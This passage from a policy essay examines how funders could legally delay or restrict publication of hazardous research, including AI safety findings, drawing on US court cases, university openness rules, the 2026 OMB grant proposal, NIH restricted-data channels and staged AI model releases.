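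Kraemer and Gostin applied both doctrines to the bird flu papers. They thought the government's request to cut material from the papers was lawful because the journals could refuse it. Officials could have violated the First Amendment if they had forced the researchers to comply, for example by threatening their funding.

### The artificial heart contract

In August 1989 the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a part of NIH, announced a five-year project on an artificial heart. Two institutions would each receive about $1.5 million. Philip Oyer, a Stanford surgeon who had worked on such devices for almost twenty years, submitted the university's proposal, which objected to a confidentiality clause in the planned contract. The ruling that followed, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Board of Tr. of Leland Stanford Un. v. Sullivan* (1991), describes how the clause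 worked:

1. Researchers had to give 45 days' notice before publishing preliminary findings.
2. If the government's contracting officer objected, they could file a written claim with that officer.
3. The officer then had another 60 days to decide the claim.
4. The decision was final unless the researchers went to court.

The official who raised the objection also ruled on the appeal, and was apparently neither a doctor nor a scientist. In 1990 Stanford signed the contract on condition that the two sides settle their dispute over the clause. When they couldn't, the institute withdrew the contract and a week later gave it to St. Louis University, which apparently had no objection. Stanford sued the health secretary, Louis Sullivan.

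The government conceded that it could not impose such a clause on scientists it wasn't paying. Judge Harold Greene therefore had to decide whether funding the research allowed it to do so, and in September 1991 he ruled for Stanford.

Greene had to explain why *Rust v. Sullivan*, which the Supreme Court had decided that May, did not control the case. The justices had upheld a rule that stopped staff at federally funded family-planning clinics from discussing abortion with patients, reasoning that a clinic could still offer abortion advice through a separate programme without federal money. Greene held that Oyer's team had no such outlet, because its members could not discuss their findings anywhere without permission, whoever was paying for their time. He also thought officials could not confine the ban to knowledge gained on the project, because they would have had to examine Oyer's thought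 processes to separate it from what he already knew.

Greene also found the clause too vague. In *Rust* the Supreme Court had described universities as a traditional place of free expression, where funding conditions must not be vague or overbroad. The clause in the heart contract covered unvalidated findings that "could create erroneous conclusions which might threaten public health or safety", and findings that might have adverse effects on the agency. Greene asked who would decide that a conclusion was erroneous, how likely the threat had to be, and whether damage to the agency's reputation would count. A university could be sure of complying only if it published just what the officer had cleared.

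The government said it wanted to protect patients from false hope. Greene replied that no official had authority to "regulate citizens' hopes", and noted that only twenty of the devices would be available anyway. He ordered the department to give Stanford the contract without requiring official approval before publication. The ruling left in place the contract's limits on disclosing patients' personal details and proprietary information, which Stanford had not challenged.

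### How far the ruling reaches

This was one trial judge's decision, and other courts don't have to follow it. In 2012, Kraemer and Gostin still treated it as the most pertinent case on unclassified research.

Greene's argument about breadth is open to challenge because he moved rather quickly from a ban on discussing the project's findings to a ban on discussing artificial hearts at all. An agency could write an AI clause that covers only results produced with its grant and explicitly lets the researchers publish everything else, which would be more like the rule in *Rust*. Stanford's side could still reply, with good reason, that a clinic doctor could give the forbidden advice in another building, but a researcher can't get the same finding elsewhere without repeating the experiment.

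A 2013 Supreme Court case left open whether the government can make research grants conditional on control over publication. A 2003 law on HIV and AIDS required private groups that wanted federal money for work overseas to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Court struck down the requirement by six votes to two, according to SCOTUSblog's *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc*. The Congressional Research Service's *Restrictions on the Speech of Recipients of Federal Funds* (2013) concludes from the case that the government has wide latitude over the message inside a funded programme but may not control speech outside it. A university would argue that scholarly publication lies outside the programme, while an agency would reply that the findings are what it paid for.

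The vagueness argument is stronger, but a later case may have weakened it too. In 1998 the Supreme Court let the National Endowment for the Arts consider "general standards of decency" when choosing grantees, and it tolerated the imprecision because the government was acting as a patron. However, that case concerned who would receive grants, whereas Stanford's contract would have let an official silence people who already had the money.

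These protections do not cover most researchers abroad. In 2020, when the anti-prostitution funding condition returned to the Supreme Court, the justices held that foreign organisations working overseas have no First Amendment rights. A US agency could therefore probably impose a stricter publication clause on a laboratory in Toronto than on one in Boston.

"Controlled unclassified information" is the label that replaced dozens of agency markings. Kraemer and Gostin expected that the more widely a restriction under this label applied, the more likely courts would be to reject it. They also worried that an agency that lost in court could classify the same result, and people who challenge a classification decision rarely win. The 1985 directive NSDD-189 already steers agencies towards classification if they want secrecy, so defeating a vague contract clause could leave researchers under stricter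 rules.

### People who sign secrecy agreements

A government lawyer defending an AI clause would probably cite *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA analyst, had agreed to let the agency review anything he wrote about it before publication, but he published a book about its work in South Vietnam without submitting the manuscript. The US Supreme Court held that he had broken a duty of trust and awarded the book's proceeds to the government. The encyclopedia article *Snepp v. United States* says the book contained no classified information and criticises the Court for avoiding the First Amendment question.

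Snepp learned about the CIA as a trusted employee, while the hypothetical AI team discovered its result itself. That difference weakens the argument that the team should keep its promise because it also signed an agreement. In the Stanford case, the government argued that it could restrict university scientists because it could have hired them instead. Greene was unpersuaded, since officials could say the same about almost any activity.

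*Snepp* would be more relevant if an agency gave the team secret material, such as a description of an unreleased model's weaknesses, in return for a promise to submit any paper that drew on it for agency review. The remedy in that case, taking the author's profits, would still have little effect because conference papers don't earn royalties.

### What a federal AI clause would need

A clause that covers any publication that "raises safety concerns" would fail Greene's questions. The longer clause proposed earlier, with its annex of listed results, should do better. But it also covers "another result that could help someone cause serious harm", and Greene objected to the word "could", among other things. A private funder can keep that phrase, but a federal agency should probably delete it and update the list more often.

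| The heart contract | An AI clause with a better chance in court |
|---|---|
| Covered any preliminary finding that could mislead the public | Covers listed results from the funded project, such as a working method for stripping a public model's safeguards |
| Let a contracting officer decide | Uses a reviewer who works in the field |
| Allowed any objection, however weak | Requires a written account of who could do what harm, and what the paper adds to published work |
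| Gave the officer 45 days and then 60 more | Sets one short deadline and treats silence as consent |
| Left the researchers to sue | Makes the agency go to court if it wants to keep the restriction |
| Could outlast the five-year contract | Ends on a fixed date, or earlier if developers repair the weakness |

The requirement that the agency go to court comes from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The Supreme Court held that a state board could hold back a film only briefly, and then had to either license it or ask a judge to ban it. It is unclear whether courts would require the same for a research grant, but an agency that followed this procedure would be in a stronger legal position.

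Even a well-drafted clause would need a strong justification. Kraemer and Gostin read the law as requiring the government to show a compelling interest before it restrains the researchers it funds. In the hypothetical team's case, an agency could argue that a sixty-day delay would let companies repair the models on their own servers before attackers learned the method. That argument supports a delay of that length fairly well but gives little support to a permanent veto, and it would fail if the team could show that similar methods were already circulating online.

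An agency could avoid most of these legal problems by only giving advice, as long as researchers are free in practice to ignore it. Kraemer and Gostin warn that informal pressure, such as a threat to prosecute a publisher, can also be unconstitutional. A programme officer's hints about grant renewal might also count as such pressure.

Review could also expose manuscripts to disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, which covers only agency records. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that data kept by a grant recipient was not an agency record because the agency had neither produced the data nor taken permanent custody of it. If officials collect and file hazardous manuscripts, those manuscripts may become agency records that anyone can request, and the agency would need a legal exemption to withhold them. It would be safer for officials to read the papers on the university's computers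 and keep only the decision.

### Private funders and English universities

The First Amendment restricts the government, so a foundation or an AI company can ask for a veto over publication without violating it. If a foundation had offered to fund Stanford's artificial heart research on that condition, Stanford could have declined the money but would have had no constitutional claim.

The distinction between government and private funders is less clear when a foundation distributes federal money on an agency's terms, or suppresses a paper because officials pressed it to. State universities are part of government, so a professor at one might argue that the university violated the First Amendment by enforcing a private funder's veto. The professor's own consent to the veto would make that a difficult case.

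English law gives more of the responsibility to the university. Under the Higher Education (Freedom of Speech) Act 2023, whose main duties took effect in August 2025, universities must take reasonably practicable steps to secure lawful free speech for their staff. This includes academics' freedom to test received wisdom and put forward controversial ideas without risking their jobs or promotion. The duty applies whether a government department or a foundation funds the research, so an English university has to consider it before agreeing to either funder's publication clause.

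The Act leaves room for judgement about what is reasonably practicable. A university could probably defend a short delay in publishing a method for removing a model's safeguards, especially if the team could still discuss the weakness in general terms. It would struggle to defend a clause that let funders suppress conclusions they disliked.

DSIT, the department behind the Alignment Project, is also bound by the Human Rights Act 1998, which protects the right to share information but allows restrictions that have a basis in law and are necessary for purposes such as public safety or preventing crime. A British department that wants to delay a dangerous paper can therefore rely on these written exceptions, while an American agency has to overcome a presumption against such a delay.

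### University openness rules

Many universities refuse restrictions that the law would allow. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) generally does not accept research on its campus if the sponsor must approve publication of the results. Stanford has a similar rule against research that requires secrecy. Both give sponsors a limited time to review papers before publication, usually to look for patentable inventions or confidential information that the sponsor supplied.

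Giving the funder thirty days to read the team's paper would therefore cause little difficulty at either university. A right to forbid publication would conflict with their rules, and so would a duty to release the method only to approved recipients, unless the university granted an exception. The lead researcher can't settle this privately with the funder, because the university normally signs the agreement.

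MIT's policy allows exceptions for sensitive technology in very rare cases, when the work is crucial to the university's educational mission and the restriction is clearly necessary for the national good. Stanford's exceptions mostly cover practical matters such as protecting research participants' privacy. An AI funder could more easily use MIT's wording, but would need much stronger evidence than a general worry about misuse.

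Some universities keep classified research off their main campus. MIT, for example, allows it at Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre. Stanford gave up its off-campus institute, now SRI International, in 1970 after protests over military research. A funder could divide AI research in a similar way, paying a campus team to study why safety training fails and an outside laboratory to test the most dangerous methods.

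Openness rules mainly limit what sponsors can demand, so researchers who decide to delay a paper for a month don't usually need an exception. A funder may therefore have more success with a clause that requires the team to consider a reviewer's advice than with one that requires approval, even if the team would follow the advice either way.

A funder that insists on approval can also look for another university. St. Louis University accepted the clause that Stanford had rejected, and it would have kept the contract without the lawsuit. One university's refusal protects its own researchers but does little to change the funder's terms unless other universities with the necessary skills also refuse.

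### The 2026 proposal on federal grants

The terms of US federal grants may soon change for all recipients. In May, the Office of Management and Budget proposed rewriting them in its *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), but the proposal was not final as of 5 December.

The proposal would affect publication partly through costs. Researchers can now use federal grants to pay the fees that some journals charge authors. According to Authors Alliance's *Grant Accounting as Publishing Policy* (2026), the proposal would reverse that default, so grants could cover the fees only if a statute required it or the agency approved them in advance, case by case. The Office argues that most awards can meet their goals without paid publication, and that publishing may serve a researcher's reputation more than the programme. UC Berkeley Library (2026) objects that the changes would threaten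 researchers' ability to share publicly funded discoveries.

The conference rules might affect AI researchers more. Grants could pay for attending a conference only if the agency expressly approved it and wrote it into the award. Machine-learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, which typically require at least one author to register. Researchers could still post a preprint for free.

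These cost rules don't forbid anyone to publish, and the Supreme Court has long held that the government doesn't infringe a right by declining to subsidise it. The timing of approval matters a lot, because officials who decide paper by paper, rather than before the project starts, could favour welcome results over awkward ones without applying any stated test of danger.

The proposal would also let agencies end a discretionary grant that no longer served programme goals, agency priorities or the national interest. The agency would have to give a brief reason but usually wouldn't have to hold a hearing. A researcher could defeat a publication veto in court and then lose the grant for some other stated reason. According to *Statement of Dr. Elizabeth Ginexi, Ph.D* (2026), NIH had already terminated or suspended at least 5,468 grants by April 2026. Courts ordered it to restore some of them.

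The Office and its critics both rely on the 2013 Supreme Court case. The Office says its proposed limits on diversity programmes and other activities apply only to work done under the grant and leave recipients free to do as they wish with their own money. Ginexi objects to a separate test that would let officials reject projects that promote "anti-American values". She argues that it would make political agreement a condition of funding. The proposal does not define "anti-American values", so her objection resembles Greene's complaint about vague standards.

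The proposal drew almost half a million responses (Roll Call, *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules*, 2026), and opponents threatened to sue. Congress then temporarily blocked it in a stopgap funding law, which passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48 (Nonprofit Brief, *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law*, 2026). The law, which President Trump signed on 2 September, bars the Office from issuing this rule or a substantially similar one through 11 December. *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, a campaign page online in early December, warns that none of the proposed funding bills would extend the block.

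AIBS, an association of biologists that opposes the proposed OMB grants rule, says in its appeal *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* that the National Science Foundation has removed provisions based only on the proposal from its draft guidance. AIBS says other agencies are still writing parts of the proposal into their own policies, so researchers could find some of these terms in their grants even if the rule never takes effect.

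## Releasing results only to selected recipients

Restricted dissemination is meant for results that are too dangerous to publish but useful enough that some people should have them. The US government wanted to use it for the bird flu methods in 2012 but had no channel ready. NIH, which had funded that research, had already run a restricted channel for human genetic data for several years. That channel protects the privacy of people who gave samples, but one for hazardous AI results would involve the same six tasks: deciding what to withhold, defining who qualifies, vetting requests, binding recipients to conditions, watching for leaks and deciding when to lift the restrictions.

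### How NIH shares genetic data

Before depositing human genetic data as their grants require, NIH-funded scientists remove names and other identifying details. They also list the uses that donors' consent forms allow, which may be as narrow as research on one disease. They can still publish their papers.

NIH decides who qualifies mainly by rank. According to Bloomfield, only tenure-track professors and scientists of equivalent seniority may apply. Applicants describe the research they want to do, and a committee of agency staff checks it against the limits in the donors' consent forms. Until 2014 the committees also judged whether a study was scientifically and ethically appropriate, which is a much vaguer test. An AI funder has no consent forms, so it would have to write the list of permitted uses itself, for example "testing or repairing a model against this method". Without such a list,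 its committee would probably end up judging applicants by how respectable they seemed.

Successful applicants for data from dbGaP, NIH's main genetic database, agree to use the data only for the approved project, not to try to identify anyone, and to report a breach within 24 hours of discovering it. Access lasts one year, after which they apply for renewal or file a closing report (NIH, *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP*). Some other data holders also ask to see what recipients write. For example, a Canadian cancer agency requires a copy of any manuscript thirty days before submission (Learned, Durbin and colleagues, *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data*, 2019). An agreement for sharing restricted AI methods would need a similar requirement, because a recipient who publishes a defence against an attack may also describe the attack.

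NIH does less to watch for leaks. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2025 that NIH had confirmed 40 violations between July 2018 and May 2024. Ten were only failures to cite the database. Seven involved research outside the approved request, seven were security breaches such as a compromised server, and in three cases unapproved people obtained data. Forty is a small number for such a large system, but there may have been other violations. NIH learned of these from annual reports, researchers' own admissions and whistleblowers, and didn't routinely check whether recipients had secured their computers.

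Stricter security requirements can also interrupt researchers' access to data. NIH raised its security standards in 2025, and that October Wake Forest University had to pause its researchers' access to NIH data because the university did not yet meet all 110 required controls (Wake Forest CTSI's *Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance* (2025)).

NIH's experience offers little help with the last task, lifting the restrictions. The donors still have an interest in privacy after a study ends, and in 2008 the agency restricted access to some public data after outside researchers showed that they could identify individuals in it. An AI method, by contrast, may become much less dangerous once developers have repaired their models, so a funder can specify in the agreement that it will publish after those repairs.

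### Long waits and fewer users

NIH received about 47,200 requests for restricted data in fiscal year 2023, according to GAO. At that year's approval rate of about 78%, roughly 10,000 failed, though some of those applicants may have succeeded on another try.

Even successful applicants often wait for months. Learned and colleagues, who were assembling data on childhood cancers from several repositories, found that a straightforward approval took two to three months and a complicated one up to six. In one case they waited a few months for permission to use a dataset, then discovered that it held the wrong kind of genetic data. The data they wanted were in another, mislabelled dataset. *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing*, a 2014 survey, reports slightly shorter waits for NIH's own database. Of 80 users, 30 had received their first data in under three months and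 another 30 in three to four.

The wait for a decision depends heavily on the committee. In comments that NIH (2017) collected from users, a researcher in Boston wrote that several committees decided within three working days, while the one at the National Cancer Institute had recently been taking two months. Some users found the process smooth, but Russ Altman of Stanford University called the system a "write only" database because data went in but rarely came out, and said that applying discouraged students and junior researchers.

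Daniel MacArthur, the geneticist whose approved requests a committee had suddenly refused after its membership changed, also ran two open databases of genetic summary statistics, which had 137,000 users in a year. NIH had approved requests for just over 4,500 investigators in the whole life of its controlled database (NIH, 2017). The comparison exaggerates the effect of the controls, since looking up a statistic is much easier than analysing thousands of individual records. *Data Sharing in the Post-Genomic World* similarly criticises an earlier study for comparing visitors to an open website with projects authorised to use a closed one.

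Better evidence comes from a 2013 article in *Science*, cited by Bloomfield, which reported that many more researchers use open datasets each year than related controlled ones. But Pereira, Gibbs and McGuire, who favour more openness, acknowledged in *Open Access Data Sharing in Genomic Research* (2014) that the added benefit of open access still needed measuring. Access controls very probably reduce use a good deal, but it is unclear by how much.

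### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing news articles. OpenAI published a paper and the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights, but held back the three larger versions and the training data because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released the second-smallest version in May, the next in August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion weights, in November.

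OpenAI used the nine months to study the risks, partly with outside research partners who received the model early. In August it said it planned to release the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or misuse of the third version changed its mind. This was a reasonable way to decide when to release the model, because outsiders knew roughly what would cause a delay.

That same month, two master's students at Brown University published their own version of the full model without waiting for OpenAI to release it. They wanted to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same, which would make partial publication futile. One of them told Shevlane and Dafoe that people who find software flaws often delay publication for only about a month, while OpenAI was taking several. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes other attempts at replication,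 including one by Connor Leahy, an independent researcher who announced a plan to release a copy in defiance of OpenAI but later decided against it.

When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse and acknowledged that motivated people could replicate such models without its help. The evidence fits both the critics' view that the delay was pointless and the supporters' view that it gave people time to prepare, although the students' version had by then been public for more than two months without any known disaster. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that the gradual process was well meant but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

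A staged release can also end before its developer intends. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a server before releasing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that someone leaked the weights twelve days later.

### Using a model without receiving it

Recipients who download NIH data or receive a model's weights can pass on their copies. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposes instead keeping an AI model on the developer's computers and letting approved users send it questions over the internet. The developer can then set different rules for different users, limit the number of questions, watch for abuse, and withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful.

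These controls work only if users can't copy or alter the model, so the developer has to keep the weights secure and watch for anyone who collects enough of the model's answers to train an imitation. OpenAI only chose which GPT-2 files to hand out and when, so that release was not structured access by Shevlane's definition.

Shevlane's argument depends on a difference between facts and instructions. A hospital can reveal one fact about a patient and conceal another. But Shevlane argues that instructions and software can't be shared in a way that allows only the good uses, because people know either too little to use the technology or enough to use it however they like. For example, Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT gave offensive answers, so they published it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either couldn't run it or found substitute code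 online and had the whole chatbot.

Safety researchers often need to look inside a model as well as question it. Shevlane suggests that they could upload a program that examines the model, and the developer would run it and send back the results. The hypothetical AI team could offer this for its edited model, so that others could test ways of detecting missing refusals without having the weights. The team couldn't protect the recipe this way, because anyone who reads those few pages has the method. For methods, a funder still has to rely on the recipients' promises.

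NIH already restricts access to some of its data. Researchers using All of Us, its collection of health and genetic records from people across the United States, must work on a cloud platform instead of downloading records. According to GAO, the platform alerts staff when somebody moves a large amount of data, and the programme carries out random audits.

### Biological models and their data

Some developers of biological AI models have tried to make them safer by leaving some data out of their training. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and its partners published the weights of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the living world. They had excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from the training data. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025) reported that researchers restored some of the missing ability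 by training Evo 2 further on 110 viruses that infect people. They could do this because the genomes of those viruses are public.

*Biological data governance in an age of AI*, a policy article in *Science* in February 2026, proposed controls on biological data, which it sorts into five levels by how much the data could help a model learn dangerous abilities. Most data would stay open. The strictest controls would apply to a small amount of new data, such as measurements of how changes in a dangerous virus affect its spread. As with any list of hazards, somebody would have to decide where each dataset belongs, and the controls couldn't recall data that laboratories have already published.

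A funder could put those levels into its grants, much as NIH requires grantees to deposit human data. NIH's own plans don't go that far. Its draft policy (NIH, 2025) covers only human data, so virus genomes fall outside it. The draft would require a controlled database to at least review requests in advance, check applicants' identities, restrict sharing with countries of concern and meet a security standard. User registration alone would not be enough. These minimum requirements would also be sensible for an AI channel.

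A system for sharing hazardous biological results with approved recipients has operated since October 2025. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere showed that AI tools could redesign toxins so that the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders missed some of them. They helped to improve the software before publishing. IBBIS, a non-profit biosecurity organisation in Geneva, now holds the sensitive data and code, sorted into tiers by hazard. Applicants state their identity and intended use, experts review the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement. The arrangement also provides for publicly releasing material that is no longer dangerous and for a successor if IBBIS can't continue.

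### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Instead, the company gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic was restricting its own product, and no funder had required it to. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

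About two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards pass some requests to a weaker model.

How much selected recipients gain from seeing results early depends on how quickly someone can make repairs. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported on a critical review of Anthropic's public list of software flaws found by AI. The security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Some repairs may be missing from the list, but the gap is large. A funder that sends a dangerous method to selected developers should therefore ask beforehand whether they have the staff to act on it, and should consider how many repairs have been made when deciding whether to extend the restriction.

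### What a small grantee could run

A university team can run a simple channel by itself. In 2019 researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that wrote fake news, to help people develop defences against it. Shevlane and Dafoe report that other researchers could for a time get the larger version by emailing the team, which made it public several months later. The hypothetical team could divide its results like this:

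| Result | Who gets it | Who runs the channel |
|---|---|---|
| A general account of the weakness | Everyone | The team publishes it |
| The recipe for the edit | Affected developers, and researchers with a stated plan to test or repair models | The team, with a university office to check identities and sign agreements |
| The edited model | Approved researchers, who send questions or test programs | A shared host with secure servers |

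Handling requests for restricted results is mostly office work. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, a survey of people who serve on genetic data committees, found that 57% of the committees received fewer than ten requests a month and 11% let a single member process a request. But 71% of the members said the work was not in their job description. An AI funder should pay for those hours and agree on who will answer requests after the grant ends, when the student who knew the method best may have left.

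The option in the third row is beyond most small teams. Shevlane proposed a central hub that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who could use which abilities. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) suggests that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that gives academics computing power, could write standard rules for such access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would put regulators in charge of the tiers. An AI company has the servers and expertise, but it might profit from the methods it hosts.

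A public body such as the AI Security Institute, or a non-profit modelled on IBBIS, seems a better host for a group of funders. The host should also cover the cost of computing. When a hospital's cloud platform replaced downloads, Learned and colleagues received an initial estimate of more than $50,000 to analyse just under 900 samples, though they later negotiated a lower price.

### Does vetting favour well-known institutions?

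A committee that doesn't know an applicant may judge them by their institution. *Evaluating re-identification risks scores in publicly available clinical trial datasets* reports that researchers received 76 of the 86 datasets they requested, which they attributed partly to their university's reputation. NIH's rule on seniority excludes junior scientists who have no professor to apply on their behalf, and one commenter in 2017 complained that groups without a lead researcher had no way to apply. AMIA, an association for medical informatics, warned NIH that complicated procedures put early-career researchers and poorer institutions at a disadvantage.

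Vetting by country is even less precise. NIH's committees used to approve requests from countries of concern, nearly all of them from China, at about the same rate as other requests. In April 2024, the agency told them to reject all new requests from those countries, citing the workload and a few requests from people whose identity or purpose seemed doubtful. According to GAO, none of the 40 confirmed violations involved those countries.

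One fair reason to prefer institutions to individuals is that a university can sign a contract, discipline its staff and lose future access, whereas a stranger who clicks "I agree" risks very little. Pereira and colleagues considered such click-through terms unenforceable. This supports requiring an institution to take responsibility for the applicant, but the institution doesn't have to be famous. A funder could pay a university or non-profit to sponsor independent researchers.

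Committees can also judge the proposed use more than the person. MacArthur's colleagues at the Broad Institute, a genetics research centre, examined 132 letters that set limits on the use of data and found that 95% fitted a standard set of categories. Software could then do much of the work of matching proposed uses to those limits, which would save time and leave less room for favouritism. Hosted access also reduces the trust required, because an unknown researcher submits a test program and receives only its results, not the recipe.

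Whoever runs the channel may also reward friendly recipients. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) points out that outside auditors may fear losing early access to a model if they report something unflattering, and proposes that a neutral third party choose the recipients. A broader complaint is that restricted access concentrates power in developers' hands. Shevlane replies that open release lets everyone use a technology but gives nobody a say in how others use it. Governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access instead of developers. This is a good argument for outside oversight, but it does little for a doctoral student whose request a committee has refused. An appeal would help that student more, and so would published refusal rates by type of institution, since an overall approval rate of 78% could hide a much lower one for small colleges.

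## How publication conditions affect who applies and what they share

A restricted channel can also hurt junior researchers more than senior ones. If the hypothetical team's recipe goes only to approved recipients, the doctoral student who found the edit may lose the paper that would have led to a job, while the professor who signed the grant agreement loses one paper among many.

Researchers build careers on publications because people outside their group can judge published work. Hiring and tenure committees count papers and ask other experts about them, and the first group to publish a discovery normally gets the credit. A doctoral student needs a thesis that examiners can read, and most universities expect to put it in a library. Papers can also help foreign researchers stay in a country. For example, someone applying for a US green card as a person of "extraordinary ability" can submit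 scholarly articles as evidence. A sixty-day hold can make a machine-learning student miss a conference and then a hiring season.

A publication condition can change who applies for a grant, what they choose to study, and what they tell colleagues. Extra money may bring back some lost applicants, but it won't do much to get researchers discussing results informally again. The funder may want researchers to drop needlessly dangerous projects, but it is a loss if they also drop work on finding and fixing weaknesses.

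### What researchers pay for openness

The best-known estimate of what openness is worth to scientists comes from *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern 2004), which compared the job offers each biologist had received before choosing one. Comparing the salaries of different people would be misleading, because the most capable scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom to publish.

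The survey covered biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral fellowship at a leading university or medical centre. The main sample had 164 job offers to 66 people, according to *Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Williams 2015). Stern asked about the salary in each offer, whether the employer let researchers publish, how strongly it encouraged them to, and whether they could continue their postdoctoral projects. When he compared offers across different people, science-oriented jobs appeared to pay slightly more, though the difference was not statistically significant. When he compared offers to the same person, they paid about 20% less. The pattern was similar for jobs outside universities alone.

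Stern's model suggests that scientists may value openness at more than that 20%. In the model, the difference in pay between an open job and an otherwise identical closed one is

$$w_{\text{open}} - w_{\text{closed}} = \gamma(\varphi\beta - \alpha)$$

Here γ is the scientist's ability, α is the value they place on openness, β is what the employer gains from a more open laboratory, and φ is the share of that gain the scientist can win in bargaining. If a scientist values openness at 30% of salary and the employer passes on gains worth 10%, the scientist's pay would be only 20% lower.

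The 20% figure is not a reliable estimate of what a funder's clause would cost, though. The sample was small, the biologists were an elite group looking for work more than twenty years ago, and a sixty-day delay presumably matters much less to a researcher than a ban. Williams also notes that the scientists may have accepted lower pay to build a record that would earn them more later, rather than because they valued openness for its own sake.

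People also vary widely around the average. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering doctoral candidates who were about to look for work. Some would not give up publishing at virtually any price, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up without compensation.

In *The Price of Silence*, a related study, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary each would accept at firms that differed only in their publishing policies. The difference between a person's two salaries is the price that person puts on publishing. Some respondents seemed to regard publishing as a burden.

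In the 2014 survey, candidates who thought themselves very able, or who had trained at top institutions, wanted more money to give up publishing. They were also more expensive to hire than other candidates even when they could publish. A funder that bans publication might therefore receive many applications and not notice that the strongest candidates had stayed away. *The Price of Silence* also reports that candidates who valued papers mainly for their careers asked for a smaller premium than those who wanted to advance knowledge. This is a difficulty for a safety funder, which presumably wants many applicants who want to advance knowledge.

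The finding that a third would need no extra pay to give up publishing probably doesn't apply to university researchers seeking a safety grant. Roach and Sauermann (2010) found in *A taste for science* that doctoral students who prefer industry have a weaker taste for science and care more about salary than those who prefer academia. These surveys also asked about hypothetical jobs, so respondents' answers didn't affect their actual pay.

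The price of secrecy may also depend on the stage of the research. Williams describes a 2008 model by the economists Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, in which scientists accept lower pay if they can choose their own projects. In the model's example, a drug worth $10 billion has to pass ten stages, each with an even chance of success. The project is worth $5 billion as it enters the last stage but only about $10 million as it enters the first. Scientists' pay matters much more relative to the project's value at the beginning than at the end, so it makes sense to leave early research to people who will work for less in exchange for freedom. By the same reasoning, a funder could afford to pay for secrecy much more easily on a nearly finished hacking tool than on exploratory research.

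There doesn't seem to be a comparable wage study of AI researchers. Their choice of jobs is also harder to study, because jobs that restrict publication often offer much higher pay and far more computing power than universities can.

### Scientists under the pathogen rules

After the anthrax letters, the US passed laws in 2001 and 2002 that required laboratories to register if they held certain dangerous microbes or toxins, known as select agents, and required people who handled them to pass a security check. These laws controlled access to the agents and left scientists free to publish, so they are only a rough guide to what a publication clause would do.

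Dias and colleagues (2010) compared the number of research papers on anthrax and Ebola with the money spent on each, before and after 2002. They did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that the rules did not cover. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, reports the results, from which the last column follows:

| Microbe | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in funding per paper |
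|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The headline of The Scientist's article on the study, *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, goes further than the figures. After allowing for a rise in the cost of *Klebsiella* papers, the cost of an anthrax paper rose about 3.7 times and that of an Ebola paper about 1.5 times. The rules can't explain all of this increase because, as Morse points out, the study didn't account for changes in the kind of research or in the cost of laboratory animals and high-containment work. Funding had also grown quickly, and laboratories may have spent much of the new money on buildings and equipment before they had results to publish.

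Under the select-agent rules, the number of papers per year rose markedly, more institutions took part, and new scientists entered the field, although many of them didn't stay. Morse suggests that some of those who left were graduate students who changed fields after their degrees. More than one prominent scientist publicly gave up select-agent research rather than comply. New money probably attracted people faster than the rules drove them away, so an AI funder that added a publication condition while doubling its budget could easily miss the condition's effect on applications.

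Collaboration changed less under the select-agent rules than one might expect. International work declined on anthrax but not on Ebola, and the scientists whom Dias and colleagues interviewed said their partnerships had survived, though exchanging samples had become slower and more tedious, particularly with foreign laboratories. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, more than 20% of select-agent researchers said the rules affected their ability to collaborate, and about 40% said they had to spend research money on security upgrades. An AI funder could at least avoid diverting research money in this way by paying separately for secure storage and review time.

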